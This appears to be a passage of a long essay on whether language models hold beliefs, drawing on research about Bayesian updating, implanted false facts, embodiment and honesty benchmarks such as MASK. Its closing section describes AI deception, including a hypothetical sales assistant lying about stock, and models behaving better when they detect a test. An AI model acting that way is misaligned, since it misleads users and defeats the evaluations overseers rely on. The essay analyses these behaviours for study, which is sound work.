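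*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) defends the weaker claim that models follow Bayes' rule only on average over different orders of the evidence. After three heads and two tails, a model might put the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.52 for one order and 0.62 for another, and still be right on average. But a conversation presents the evidence in only one order, so a user gets a single estimate rather than the average.

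The drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same question repeatedly, taking its earlier answers into account. Its probabilities drifted at first and then settled into a coherent distribution, though a coherent distribution can still favor the wrong answer.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of flipping biased coins. The models often began with poor expectations about the coin but broadly followed Bayes' rule as results accumulated. The results also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on a system for finding scientific hypotheses worth testing, reports a more extreme case. After a model with a strong prior about a hypothesis saw new experimental evidence, the probability it assigned to the hypothesis fell to 0.51, as though the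 model had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

Models can also revise too little, an error known as conservatism. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B during poker games. The model's probabilities for an opponent's hand were slightly closer to those implied by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's play. It also severely neglected base rates.

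It isn't clear how much increasing a model's size helps it follow Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and how consistently it followed the theorem. However, a summary of the study on a co-author's website uses a different measure and reports a result that went against the researchers' expectations. The trend may therefore depend on how one measures consistency.

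### A model's revisions against its own numbers

A model can break Bayes' rule because it starts from bad probabilities or because it combines them badly. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) examine the second problem. As Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) describe the design in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the model itself supplies a prior for each of four fixed hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each. Chen and colleagues multiply each prior by its likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior implied by the model's own numbers. They then measure how far the model's actual posterior is from this one.

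Suppose a model considers four diagnoses equally likely and says that a rash would occur in 80%, 40%, 20% and 20% of patients with each. After seeing a rash, it should give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If it gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, one can measure the discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *q* ln(*q* / *b*),

where *q* is the probability the model gives a diagnosis and *b* is the one Bayes' rule gives. Here the divergence is 0.10. It would be zero if the two distributions matched.

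Chen and colleagues call a model's deviation from Bayesian updating the "information processing gap". They tested several ways for language models to take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so combining them correctly does not help.

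Suppose, for example, that a patient has a 10% chance of an infection, and that fever and chills are each three times as likely with the infection as without it. A model that treats the two symptoms as independent multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 3 twice and arrives at 50%. But if nearly everyone with a fever also has chills, the second symptom adds almost no evidence, and the right answer is about 25%. A model that makes the same independence assumption but gives 30% violates Bayes' rule by its own numbers, yet is much closer to the right answer. Conservatism could help a person in the same way when pieces of evidence overlap.

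A small gap therefore indicates consistency, not accuracy. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the same point about the statistician Arnold Zellner's older measure of information loss, which concerns coherence with the prior and the likelihood rather than closeness to the truth.

### What written reasoning adds

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models revise better when they can reason in writing before they answer. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model tried to identify 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal, so the game tested whether its revisions were consistent with those estimates. In a second task, the model received prior probabilities for eight classes of fictional protein, along with the exact probability of each result of six experiments for each class. It then chose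 experiments and revised its probabilities after each result.

Without written reasoning, all five models soon diverged from Bayes' rule in both tasks. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal throughout. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's revisions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

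A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but without a way to run one, it reported made-up results or used crude approximations. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal. This shows that a model can use Bayes' rule as a method, as a doctor might with a calculator. The task provides little evidence about how a model revises opinions it already has, because the researchers supplied the probabilities for the proteins.

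Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities would let someone profit by betting against it, whatever happened. For example, a model that gives the two teams in a final probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return exactly 1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers allowed such bets more than half the time for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. These models could apply the rules when their earlier answers were in view, but they had no lasting set of probabilities to keep consistent. People also contradict what they said a month earlier, but they can remember having said it.

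Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. BASIL cites earlier work in which language models strayed further from Bayes' rule than people did. But in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models came close to the rule when judging whether someone was a doctor or a nurse, as people had in a 2019 study. The order of the questions affected the models' answers more than people's. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that reasoning made models' inferences more like people's, although the models still gathered evidence differently.

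### Training a model to revise

Training can also change how a model learns within a conversation. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about each of these, but it can revise its guess when it sees which flight she chooses. An ideal Bayesian assistant was right 81% of the time, more often than people or ordinary language models were.

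Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two versions of the small model Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the flights users chose and the other on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The second agreed with the ideal assistant on 84% of new cases, compared with 69% for the first and about a third for the original model. One reason may be that a user's choice in the first round depends on preferences nobody could yet know, whereas the ideal assistant's guess, even when wrong, shows how much one can conclude from the evidence so far.

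The researchers also used linear equations to estimate each model's probabilities for the user's preferences from its internal activity. The estimates from the version with Bayesian training were closer to the ideal. When the researchers transferred that model's internal beliefs into the other version, its recommendations improved, but not to the same level. So the two versions differed both in what they represented about the user and in how they used it. This is good evidence that training can produce a usable belief about a user, in the engineer's sense, though only for one narrow task.

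### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model holds a new fact by implanting 24 false ones, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. These included plausible recent events, technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and absurd claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. They used three methods. The first put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by another model. The second edited selected weights directly. The third trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that presented the fact as true.

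The first test was whether the false fact affected a model's other answers. A model taught that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the correct 350°F, might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Both prompting and training on documents led models to use most of the false facts in such tasks. Direct editing usually failed, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the rest.

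The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their prompts often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test on Qwen3 32B. Models held the absurd facts less firmly. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

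However, resistance to challenge is an ambiguous sign of belief. Someone who reasons well gives way to good arguments, and here the opponent was right. The model had been trained on 40,000 documents that supported the falsehood, so some resistance was reasonable. But a person who discovered that one author had written all 40,000 would stop treating them as separate pieces of evidence. The model barely changed its answers even when told that its training had included something false. People also often keep relying on a detail in a news story after learning that it was wrong.

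Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with truth probes, classifiers that separate true sentences from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most false facts as true after either prompting or training on documents. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. These probes found most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted by training. The probes may have detected something other than disbelief, since the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

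### How much each learner reads

Language models also learn from far more text than children do, as the Llama 3 figures showed. Felin and Holweg calculate in *Theory Is All You Need* that a person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need over 164,000 years to get through 13 trillion words, roughly the amount they cite for the latest models of early 2024. Children mostly hear informal, repetitive speech from people who are doing things with them, while models learn mainly from edited writing. Children also see and touch much of what the words describe, and evolution has shaped the brains they learn with.

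Concepts may partly explain how people learn from less data. In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2026) imagine a farmer who wants to know how well two fertilizers work but can run only one trial. If he thinks they are unrelated, a trial of one teaches him nothing about the other. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can test them together and learn about both.

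Let ρ be the correlation he expects between the two effects, and suppose that his uncertainty about each effect and the random variation in the harvest both have a variance of 1. The best single trial then reduces his average variance by

(1 + ρ)² / (2(2 + ρ)).

With no known connection, ρ is 0 and the reduction is 0.25. When ρ is 0.8, the same harvest gives a reduction of 0.58, more than twice as much. Davies and Sankar prove that concepts help more when a few of them explain most of what the learner wants to know. The benefit can grow over the first few observations, but it disappears as the number of observations increases without limit. In a related experiment in Uganda, farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data.

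Davies and Sankar suggest that people currently have an advantage over AI in using concepts. Their mathematics doesn't show this, because it applies to any learner, human or machine, that knows how the unknowns are related. The network that learned to add by placing numbers around a circle found such a relation on its own, but only after a great deal of training.

### Believing ahead of the data

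Felin and Holweg think people and language models differ in kind, not just in quantity. In their view, a language model's output reflects patterns in text that people have already written, so it can only be backward-looking. People, by contrast, form theories about cause and effect and use them to intervene in the world and produce new data. A person can therefore reasonably hold a belief that the available data do not yet support, or even seem to contradict. They call this mismatch a data-belief asymmetry.

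Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1903 a reader of the published evidence had good reason to be pessimistic. Eminent scientists had dismissed the idea, the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a crash, and Samuel Langley's powered aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice that autumn. Wilbur and Orville Wright had meanwhile broken the problem into parts, such as lift and control. When their gliders produced less lift than expected from the published tables, they built a wind tunnel to make their own measurements. They made their first powered flight nine days after Langley's second failure. A system that predicted the future of flight from what most people had written would have been wrong.

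A Bayesian can accept this history without accepting that the Wrights' belief went beyond their evidence. They had seen birds, which are heavier than air, and their theory affected how strongly a failure counted against powered flight. Suppose two people each give powered flight a 50% chance of succeeding soon. One thinks that if it were possible, Langley would have had only a 20% chance of failing, so his failure lowers her credence to 17%. The other thinks his design was so poor that he had a 90% chance of failing anyway, so her credence falls only to 47%. Both followed Bayes' rule but used different likelihoods. Felin and Holweg could fairly answer that the rule doesn't explain where the second person got her theory, which is what interests them.

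The Wrights also did not need to think they would probably succeed. Like the doctor who treats at a 15% probability of disease, an inventor can reasonably act on an idea he thinks is probably false if the possible gain is large enough. Hindsight can also mislead us here, because inventors of perpetual motion machines held beliefs that went beyond their data too, and their confidence felt no different from the Wrights'.

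Felin and Holweg's description best fits a model before post-training, when its only task is to predict text. Developers now also reward models for correct answers, which may not be the most common ones. Filbry's models chose their own experiments and learned from results that no one had written down before. But the researchers had given them the list of protein classes and the probabilities, whereas the Wrights had to work out what to measure and build the apparatus to measure it.

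## Bodies and the cost of being wrong

The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal risked his life on his predictions about wings, whereas a language model can write something false about wings without any consequence to itself. Several neuroscientists and philosophers think this difference affects what "prediction" and "belief" mean, because brains evolved to keep bodies alive.

### Predictions that regulate

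Blood sugar, temperature and oxygen must stay within narrow limits for a person to survive. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and early researcher in cybernetics (the study of control through feedback), called such quantities essential variables. According to an article in Nautilus, the main reason for having a brain is to keep them within their limits.

Interoception is the sense of the body's internal condition. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood* argues that predictive processing may apply more naturally to interoception than to sight. An unexpected sight is often harmless and may be worth a closer look, but an unexpected level of blood sugar is probably a problem. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, conclude that the brain's models of the body should be geared to controlling it rather than describing it accurately.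 They use "beliefs" to mean probability distributions encoded by brain cells, not conscious thoughts. A belief in their sense is therefore close to an engineer's belief state.

A prediction used for control works like the setting on a thermostat. Some researchers call such a setting a prediction, but a person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees is choosing the temperature that the heating will bring about, not forecasting it.

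### Free energy and falling blood sugar

Active inference, a theory developed largely by Karl Friston, puts forecasting and control into one formula. As Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, explain, an organism can reduce a quantity called free energy either by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations or by acting to change its sensations. When there are only a few possible hidden states, free energy is

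*F* = Σ *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*o*, *s*)].

Here *o* is the signal the organism receives and *s* is a hidden state that might have caused it. The organism currently gives each state a probability *q*(*s*), and *p*(*o*, *s*) is the probability that its generative model gives to that state and that signal occurring together. The sum runs over all the states. The same quantity can be written as

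*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the organism's current belief and the posterior that Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative. The second term, −ln *p*(*o*), called surprise, measures how improbable the signal was under the model. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, which is why *Active Inference for Learning and Development in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents* describes it as an upper bound.

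Suppose a woman has skipped lunch and starts to feel shaky. Her brain's model gives healthy blood sugar a probability of 0.9 and low blood sugar 0.1. It gives shakiness a probability of 0.8 if her blood sugar is low and 0.1 if it is healthy. The probability of feeling shaky is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If her brain ignored the signal and kept its belief at 0.1 and 0.9, free energy would be

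0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.08) + 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.09) = 2.09.

Revising the belief by Bayes' rule raises the probability of low blood sugar to 0.08 / 0.17, or 0.47, and lowers free energy to 1.77. That equals the surprise of the signal, so revising this belief further cannot lower free energy. She can still lower it by eating. Once the shakiness stops, she receives a signal that has a probability of 0.83 under her model, and free energy can fall to 0.19.

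She could also reduce surprise without eating if her brain came to expect low blood sugar. With a prior of 0.9 for low blood sugar, the surprise of feeling shaky would be only 0.31, and she might faint without being surprised. To explain why animals don't do this, the theory has to treat some expectations about the body as nearly fixed. These expectations act as goals, and an organism that abandoned them whenever the evidence went against them would soon die.

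The full account includes responses other than revising and eating. According to *Interoceptive inference*, the change in expectations is felt as hunger, which is itself unexpected if it lasts. The body can then break down its fat stores, or the person can look for something sweet. Which response prevails depends partly on whether food is available and on the precision the brain gives to each error. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* points out that reflexes alone can't keep an animal alive in a complex environment. To choose between actions, the animal has to compare signals it hasn't received yet. Parr and colleagues explain that the theory uses *expected* free energy to make this comparison. This measure favours actions likely to lead to preferred states and actions likely to be informative.

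Experimental support is modest. In *Interoceptive accuracy moderates the response to a glucose load*, researchers gave 100 women a glucose drink, an artificially sweetened drink, water or nothing. Women who were better at sensing their own bodies lost more of their hunger after either sweet drink, although only one contained sugar. This fits the idea that hunger partly reflects what the brain expects, but women who notice their bodies more might simply report bigger changes. The women with better body sensing also had lower blood sugar after drinking glucose, which a difference in reporting can't explain. But the researchers couldn't assign women to be more or less accurate, so something else about them may be responsible. In 2016 Seth and Friston acknowledged that there was still no direct evidence for this kind of inference about the body.

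The formula applies to both organisms and machines. If *o* is the next token, −ln *p*(*o*) is the log loss used to train language models. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* notes that minimizing free energy is equivalent to maximizing the "evidence lower bound", a standard objective in machine learning. The difference is that the woman's brain uses its prediction of healthy blood sugar to make her act until she has it.

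A post-trained language model is partly similar because its token probabilities also combine a forecast with a tendency to produce certain results. But developers chose the rewards that shaped that tendency, and the model doesn't break down when it produces a bad reply.

### Does meaning have to start with action?

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and AI systems learn about the world in opposite orders. A child handles cups, and breaks a few, before she learns the word "fragile". She then connects the word to things she can already predict and do. AI developers usually train a system on text first, then connect images and movements to what it has learned. Many robots use vision-language-action models, which often start from a trained language model. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training passive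 because someone else selects the data.

Suppose someone asks a robot to pass a cup and be careful because it is fragile. The robot needs to know where the cup is, whether it is within reach and how to grip it without breaking it. The robot may also need to anticipate how the person will react if it drops the cup. Pezzulo and colleagues doubt that language alone can provide all this knowledge. An animal's actions also test its model of the world. For example, a person who wrongly expects a cup to be empty will discover the mistake when she lifts it.

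They cite evidence that brains are organised around movement from the start. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, the activity kept passing through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. On this view, the worm has a minimal model of what its body can do, and the model includes little about its surroundings. In mammals, cells that track position seem to be partly organised before the animal explores anywhere, and movement then aligns them with real places.

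Some of the same circuits are active in more abstract tasks. In rats, cells that respond to particular places can also respond to particular pitches as the rat changes the pitch of a sound. In people, activity in a related region shows a similar pattern when they compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. This suggests that evolution reused navigation circuits, but a system without that history might still reach the same conclusions about the characters.

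In a related argument, some philosophers say that an animal's predictions must be accurate enough to act on and use little enough energy to be worth making. A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. If it misses the animal, it must spend energy climbing back. A rat at a fork in a familiar maze may pause while cells in its hippocampus become active as though it were running down one arm, which can save it a wasted trip. A body also supplies details that a general rule leaves out. A ballet dancer learning salsa can use her sense of balance, whereas a language model can describe the steps without feeling a partner's lead.

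These are good explanations of why animals predict as they do, but they don't show that passive learning produces no meaning. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether passive learning will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space. They also can't yet say which features of biological learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. People who have been almost unable to move since infancy can learn what "fragile" means and hold beliefs about cups. But they still have bodies that need food and warmth, so they are evidence only against the claim that a believer must learn by handling things.

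### Four costs

People who claim that a machine has nothing to lose often confuse the energy it uses, the penalty in its training, the losses described in its task and harm to the machine itself.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, much of it for activity that continues whether or not anything is happening outside. Nvidia rates its H100, a chip widely used to run language models, at up to 700 watts. One chip can serve many conversations at once, so these figures don't give the energy per prediction. Computing a token takes the same amount of work whether the token is right or wrong, but the tick uses extra energy after a mistake because it has to climb back up the plant. The tick also has to find that energy itself, while a company pays for the language model's electricity.

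The training penalty does depend on error, and the training program changes the model's weights to reduce the penalty. This is more like natural selection than a person's regret. People who misjudged which berries were safe died, and people today have inherited the survivors' tastes without being poisoned themselves. Similarly, a model's behaviour in a conversation reflects penalties for errors it made in training, not for errors it makes in the conversation.

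A task's instructions can also specify a loss, for example that missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Both a doctor and a language model can use that ratio to choose a decision threshold, though the models that Yamin and colleagues tested did so unreliably. Whether the doctor or the model decides, the patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. A doctor may feel that harm as her own, but she could follow the same threshold out of duty or because her hospital required it.

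Harm to the predictor is the consequence of error that most clearly separates people from today's language models. The woman who misjudges her blood sugar may faint, and the doctor who makes a serious mistake may lose her licence. When a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, its weights stay the same and it can answer the next customer at once. Its developer may later retrain or withdraw it, but only if somebody notices the error and decides to act, whereas fainting can follow directly from the woman's mistake.

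### Do stakes change what someone believes?

Some philosophers argue that what is at stake for a person can affect whether she knows or believes something, even if her evidence stays the same. This view is called pragmatic encroachment.

The best-known example comes from Keith DeRose. A man wants to deposit his pay on a Friday, but the queue at the bank is long. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If an important cheque will bounce unless he deposits the money before Monday, many philosophers hesitate to say that he knows, although his memory is just as good. DeRose thought that the standard for applying the word "know" is higher in some conversations than in others. Jason Stanley argued instead that the man's own stakes affect whether he knows, and Jeremy Fantl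 and Matthew McGrath defended a similar view on the grounds that a person can reasonably act on what she knows.

Brian Weatherson proposed that stakes affect knowledge by affecting belief. Roughly, someone believes a claim only if taking it for granted would not change her choices about anything that matters to her at the time. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.95 probability that her pharmacy is open until six. Going now is inconvenient, which counts as a loss of 1. If she goes later, she loses nothing if the pharmacy is open and *L* if it has closed, so waiting has an expected loss of 0.05*L*.

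If she wants shampoo and *L* is 5, the average loss from waiting is 0.25, so she should wait. If she needs an inhaler tonight and *L* is 1,000, the average loss is 50, so she should go now. If she took the closing time for granted, she would wait in both cases. On Weatherson's account, she therefore believes that the pharmacy is open until six when she wants shampoo, but not when she needs the inhaler.

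A critic can reply that her belief is the same in both cases and only the risk is different. She still thinks the pharmacy closes at six but won't risk her health on it, and the decision threshold already explains why she leaves early. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose, Edouard Machery and colleagues found little evidence that raising the stakes changes whether ordinary people say that someone knows something. That weakens the argument from intuition, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge should be enough to justify acting.

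Even if pragmatic encroachment is correct, it doesn't imply that machines lack beliefs, because it says that high stakes make belief and knowledge harder to have, and a system with no stakes would face the lowest standard. Weatherson's condition alone would make belief far too easy for such a system. If a system has no preferences, taking a claim for granted can't change its choices, so it would count as believing every claim and its negation. The account therefore needs another requirement, such as a credence above one half.

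The consequences of a wrong answer may also fall on someone other than the system that gives it. Two customers can type the same question about when a pharmacy closes, one wanting shampoo and the other needing an inhaler. "Six" may be good enough for the first, but the second would benefit more from knowing that there is a 5% chance the pharmacy will be closed.

### Agents, robots and artificial needs

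Language models no longer only absorb text, because developers now train them to act as agents. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the fault. During training, success may also bring a reward that changes the agent's weights. Its actions therefore have consequences, but a failed program doesn't endanger the agent the way low blood sugar endangers a person, and a larger reward isn't necessarily good for the agent.

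A robot built by Josh Bongard and colleagues in 2006 used its body to test its own predictions. *Interoceptive inference* describes how the four-legged robot started without information about its own shape. It compared several possible models of its body by how well they predicted the signals from its joints, then chose movements for which the best models made different predictions. When the researchers removed a leg, its predictions failed, so it repeated the process and found a new way to walk. The robot largely meets the demand that models be tested through action. However, it did not have the goal of staying alive, and losing a leg only changed what it had to predict.

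In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing needs. Their agent, in a simulated environment, has three needs, and meeting one doesn't make up for neglecting another. They give the example of an animal in a burning building that is badly overheated and badly short of air. If it only lowered the total of its needs, it would suffocate while keeping cool. The agent has no direct access to its simulated body, so it infers from limited signals which need is most urgent. It then chooses actions according to how confident it is that they will help.

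Solms and colleagues think language models lack "existential stakes", whereas their own agent moves towards oblivion if it is wrong about its needs. They want to know whether such an agent could have feelings, and discuss a test often used on animals. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs with no nutritional value, and many researchers take this as a sign that the fish like the effect. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place whose signals wrongly suggested that a need was being met. They don't report a result, and they concede that this behaviour alone wouldn't prove the agent has feelings, since a simple program with a faulty sensor could also pass the test.

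The agent's estimates can differ from its actual needs, which matters more for the question of belief. It can "believe" that it is being fed while its simulated energy runs down, and this error has consequences for the agent. But Solms and colleagues also say that the program runs the same way every time they start it. They can restart an agent that has "died", which nobody can do for the woman. *The Problem of Meaning* raises the wider objection that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, and that real autonomy might require a material body. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, although a simulated chess player does choose moves. The agent has needs if having a need means only that a limit guides one's choices, but if it means that one can be harmed, the simulation doesn't settle whether anything has been harmed.

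### What stakes do for a belief

Having something to lose isn't enough for belief. The bacteria that follow magnetic fields away from toxic oxygen can die if they go the wrong way, but Dretske didn't think they had beliefs. A particular belief also doesn't need to have consequences for the believer. Someone can believe that Neptune has rings, say why, and be ready to change her mind if astronomers did, even though she would lose nothing by being wrong.

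A defender of embodiment can answer that she can hold an idle belief about Neptune only because she is a living creature whose life depends on other beliefs she holds. That may be how people came to have beliefs. But to show that all belief requires a body to protect, she would need to explain what would go wrong with her belief about Neptune if she had no such body. She could still revise it in response to evidence and combine it with what she knows about other planets.

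Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily responses to possible outcomes guide people's decisions. He and his colleagues had people choose cards from four decks, two of which led to losses in the long run. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, and they learned to avoid those decks. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain didn't show this response, and some of them kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. Later researchers have disputed whether the missing bodily signals caused the poor choices, but the patients who identified the bad decks seem to have had the right belief and failed to use it well.

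Having a body and being harmed by mistakes are therefore better seen as part of why people use beliefs as they do than as requirements for having beliefs. They do affect the meaning of "prediction", because a brain's expectation of healthy blood sugar is partly a goal, unlike a forecast of the next word in a document. They also help explain how sure a person needs to be of a belief before she acts on it, and when she checks it. Someone about to inject her own insulin will probably read the dose twice without being told to. A language model may check a dose just as carefully, but only if its training or instructions lead it to.

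## How AI safety research uses these words

A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose may have made a mistake, or it may have worked out the right dose and written a different one. The patient is in the same danger either way, but better medical training could correct only the mistake, because in the other case the system already had the right answer. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing harm, therefore want to separate error from dishonesty, and they usually do so according to what the system believes.

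### Lies, deception and tests

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to accept as true. A neighbour who thinks the pharmacy is open but says it is shut has therefore lied, even if it is in fact shut.

Deception also requires someone to end up with a false belief. James Edwin Mahon discusses a traditional definition in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It comes to three conditions. A deceives B about a claim *p* if

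- A intentionally causes B to believe *p*,
- *p* is false, and
- A believes that *p* is false.

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The victim must have beliefs, but the machine need only show a regular pattern of behaviour, so the definition avoids the question of whether machines have beliefs.

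Suppose an online shop's AI sales assistant, trained with rewards for completed sales, tells a customer there are "only two left" of a kettle when the warehouse has forty. The customer believes it and buys one. If the assistant has looked up the stock and uses the figure of forty elsewhere, such as to cancel a delivery, we have some basis for saying it believes the phrase is false. If we also attribute an intention to it, it meets all three of Mahon's conditions. If instead it has no access to the stock figures and has only learned that the phrase leads to sales, it does not believe the phrase is false, so on the traditional definition it has not deceived the customer. Park's definition applies in both cases, provided that the assistant uses the phrase regularly because it sells kettles.

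Park's definition is more useful to a regulator, who wants the false claims to stop regardless of their cause. A developer who wants to fix the assistant also needs to know whether it had the right figure. If it didn't, connecting it to the stock records might help. If it did, the developer would have to change what it does with the figure.

Safety researchers also worry about evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In a person, that recognition would be a belief about her own situation, but a much simpler mechanism without beliefs can also defeat a test. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only then. A language model could likewise behave better on prompts that resemble tests without representing itself as the subject of one. Whether the word "awareness" applies matters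 more when researchers want to predict what the model will do in a new kind of test.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests of honesty actually measure knowledge. A model that has learned more facts gives fewer false answers, even if it is just as likely to lie. Their own test, MASK, compares what a model writes under pressure to lie with what it writes when it has no apparent reason to.

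Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat that answer as the model's belief, *B*. They then give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement on behalf of someone the truth would embarrass. Another language model extracts the claim, *S*, from the reply. The model has lied if *S* differs from *B*, and its belief is inaccurate if *B* differs from the truth. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4% and writes 4% under pressure is honest but inaccurate.

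Ten well-known models lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also often avoided the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but have lower honesty scores (−0.60). The finding that honesty and accuracy are separate is more lasting than the rates themselves, which are poor evidence about current systems because these models are now old.

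The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, and a model is never counted as lying on an example where the researchers find no stable belief. A model can therefore score higher because it has fewer stable beliefs. For example, a small model might have stable beliefs on 50 of 100 examples and lie on 20 of those, while a large one has stable beliefs on 90 and lies on 36. Both lie on 40% of the examples where they have a belief, but the small model scores 80% for honesty and the large one 64%. Ren and colleagues found that larger models had consistent answers more often, so this could explain part of the negative correlation.

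Unstable beliefs would cause a more serious problem if the checks missed them. If a model's answer depends on how the question is framed, and the neutral questions resemble one another, a different answer under pressure would be another effect of framing rather than a departure from a belief. The pressure prompts also often assign the model a role, and a character's false statement need not be meant to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and don't check for it separately.

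MASK offers some evidence that the statements it classifies as lies are in fact lies. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, it was asked, outside its role, whether it had told the truth. Its answers agreed with MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases. This shows that the model could usually recognise a false statement afterwards, but not that it represented the statement as false while writing it. In another test, a system prompt with a request for honesty raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. MASK therefore partly measures how a model resolves conflicting instructions.

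*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a category of prompts that privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. This category involves no belief questions, and the researchers take the fact in the prompt to be what the model believes. That is reasonable for a plain statement about, say, a product's defects, but when someone argued against a fact that Slocum's models had only from a prompt, the models often abandoned it.

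MASK also has to assume that models answer the neutral questions honestly. If a model gave the same false answer with and without pressure, the benchmark would classify it as honest but mistaken. Researchers may suspect dishonesty when a capable model gets an easy fact wrong, but they can't use this clue when they don't know the answer themselves.

### Questions that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in a 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about things its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically and proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

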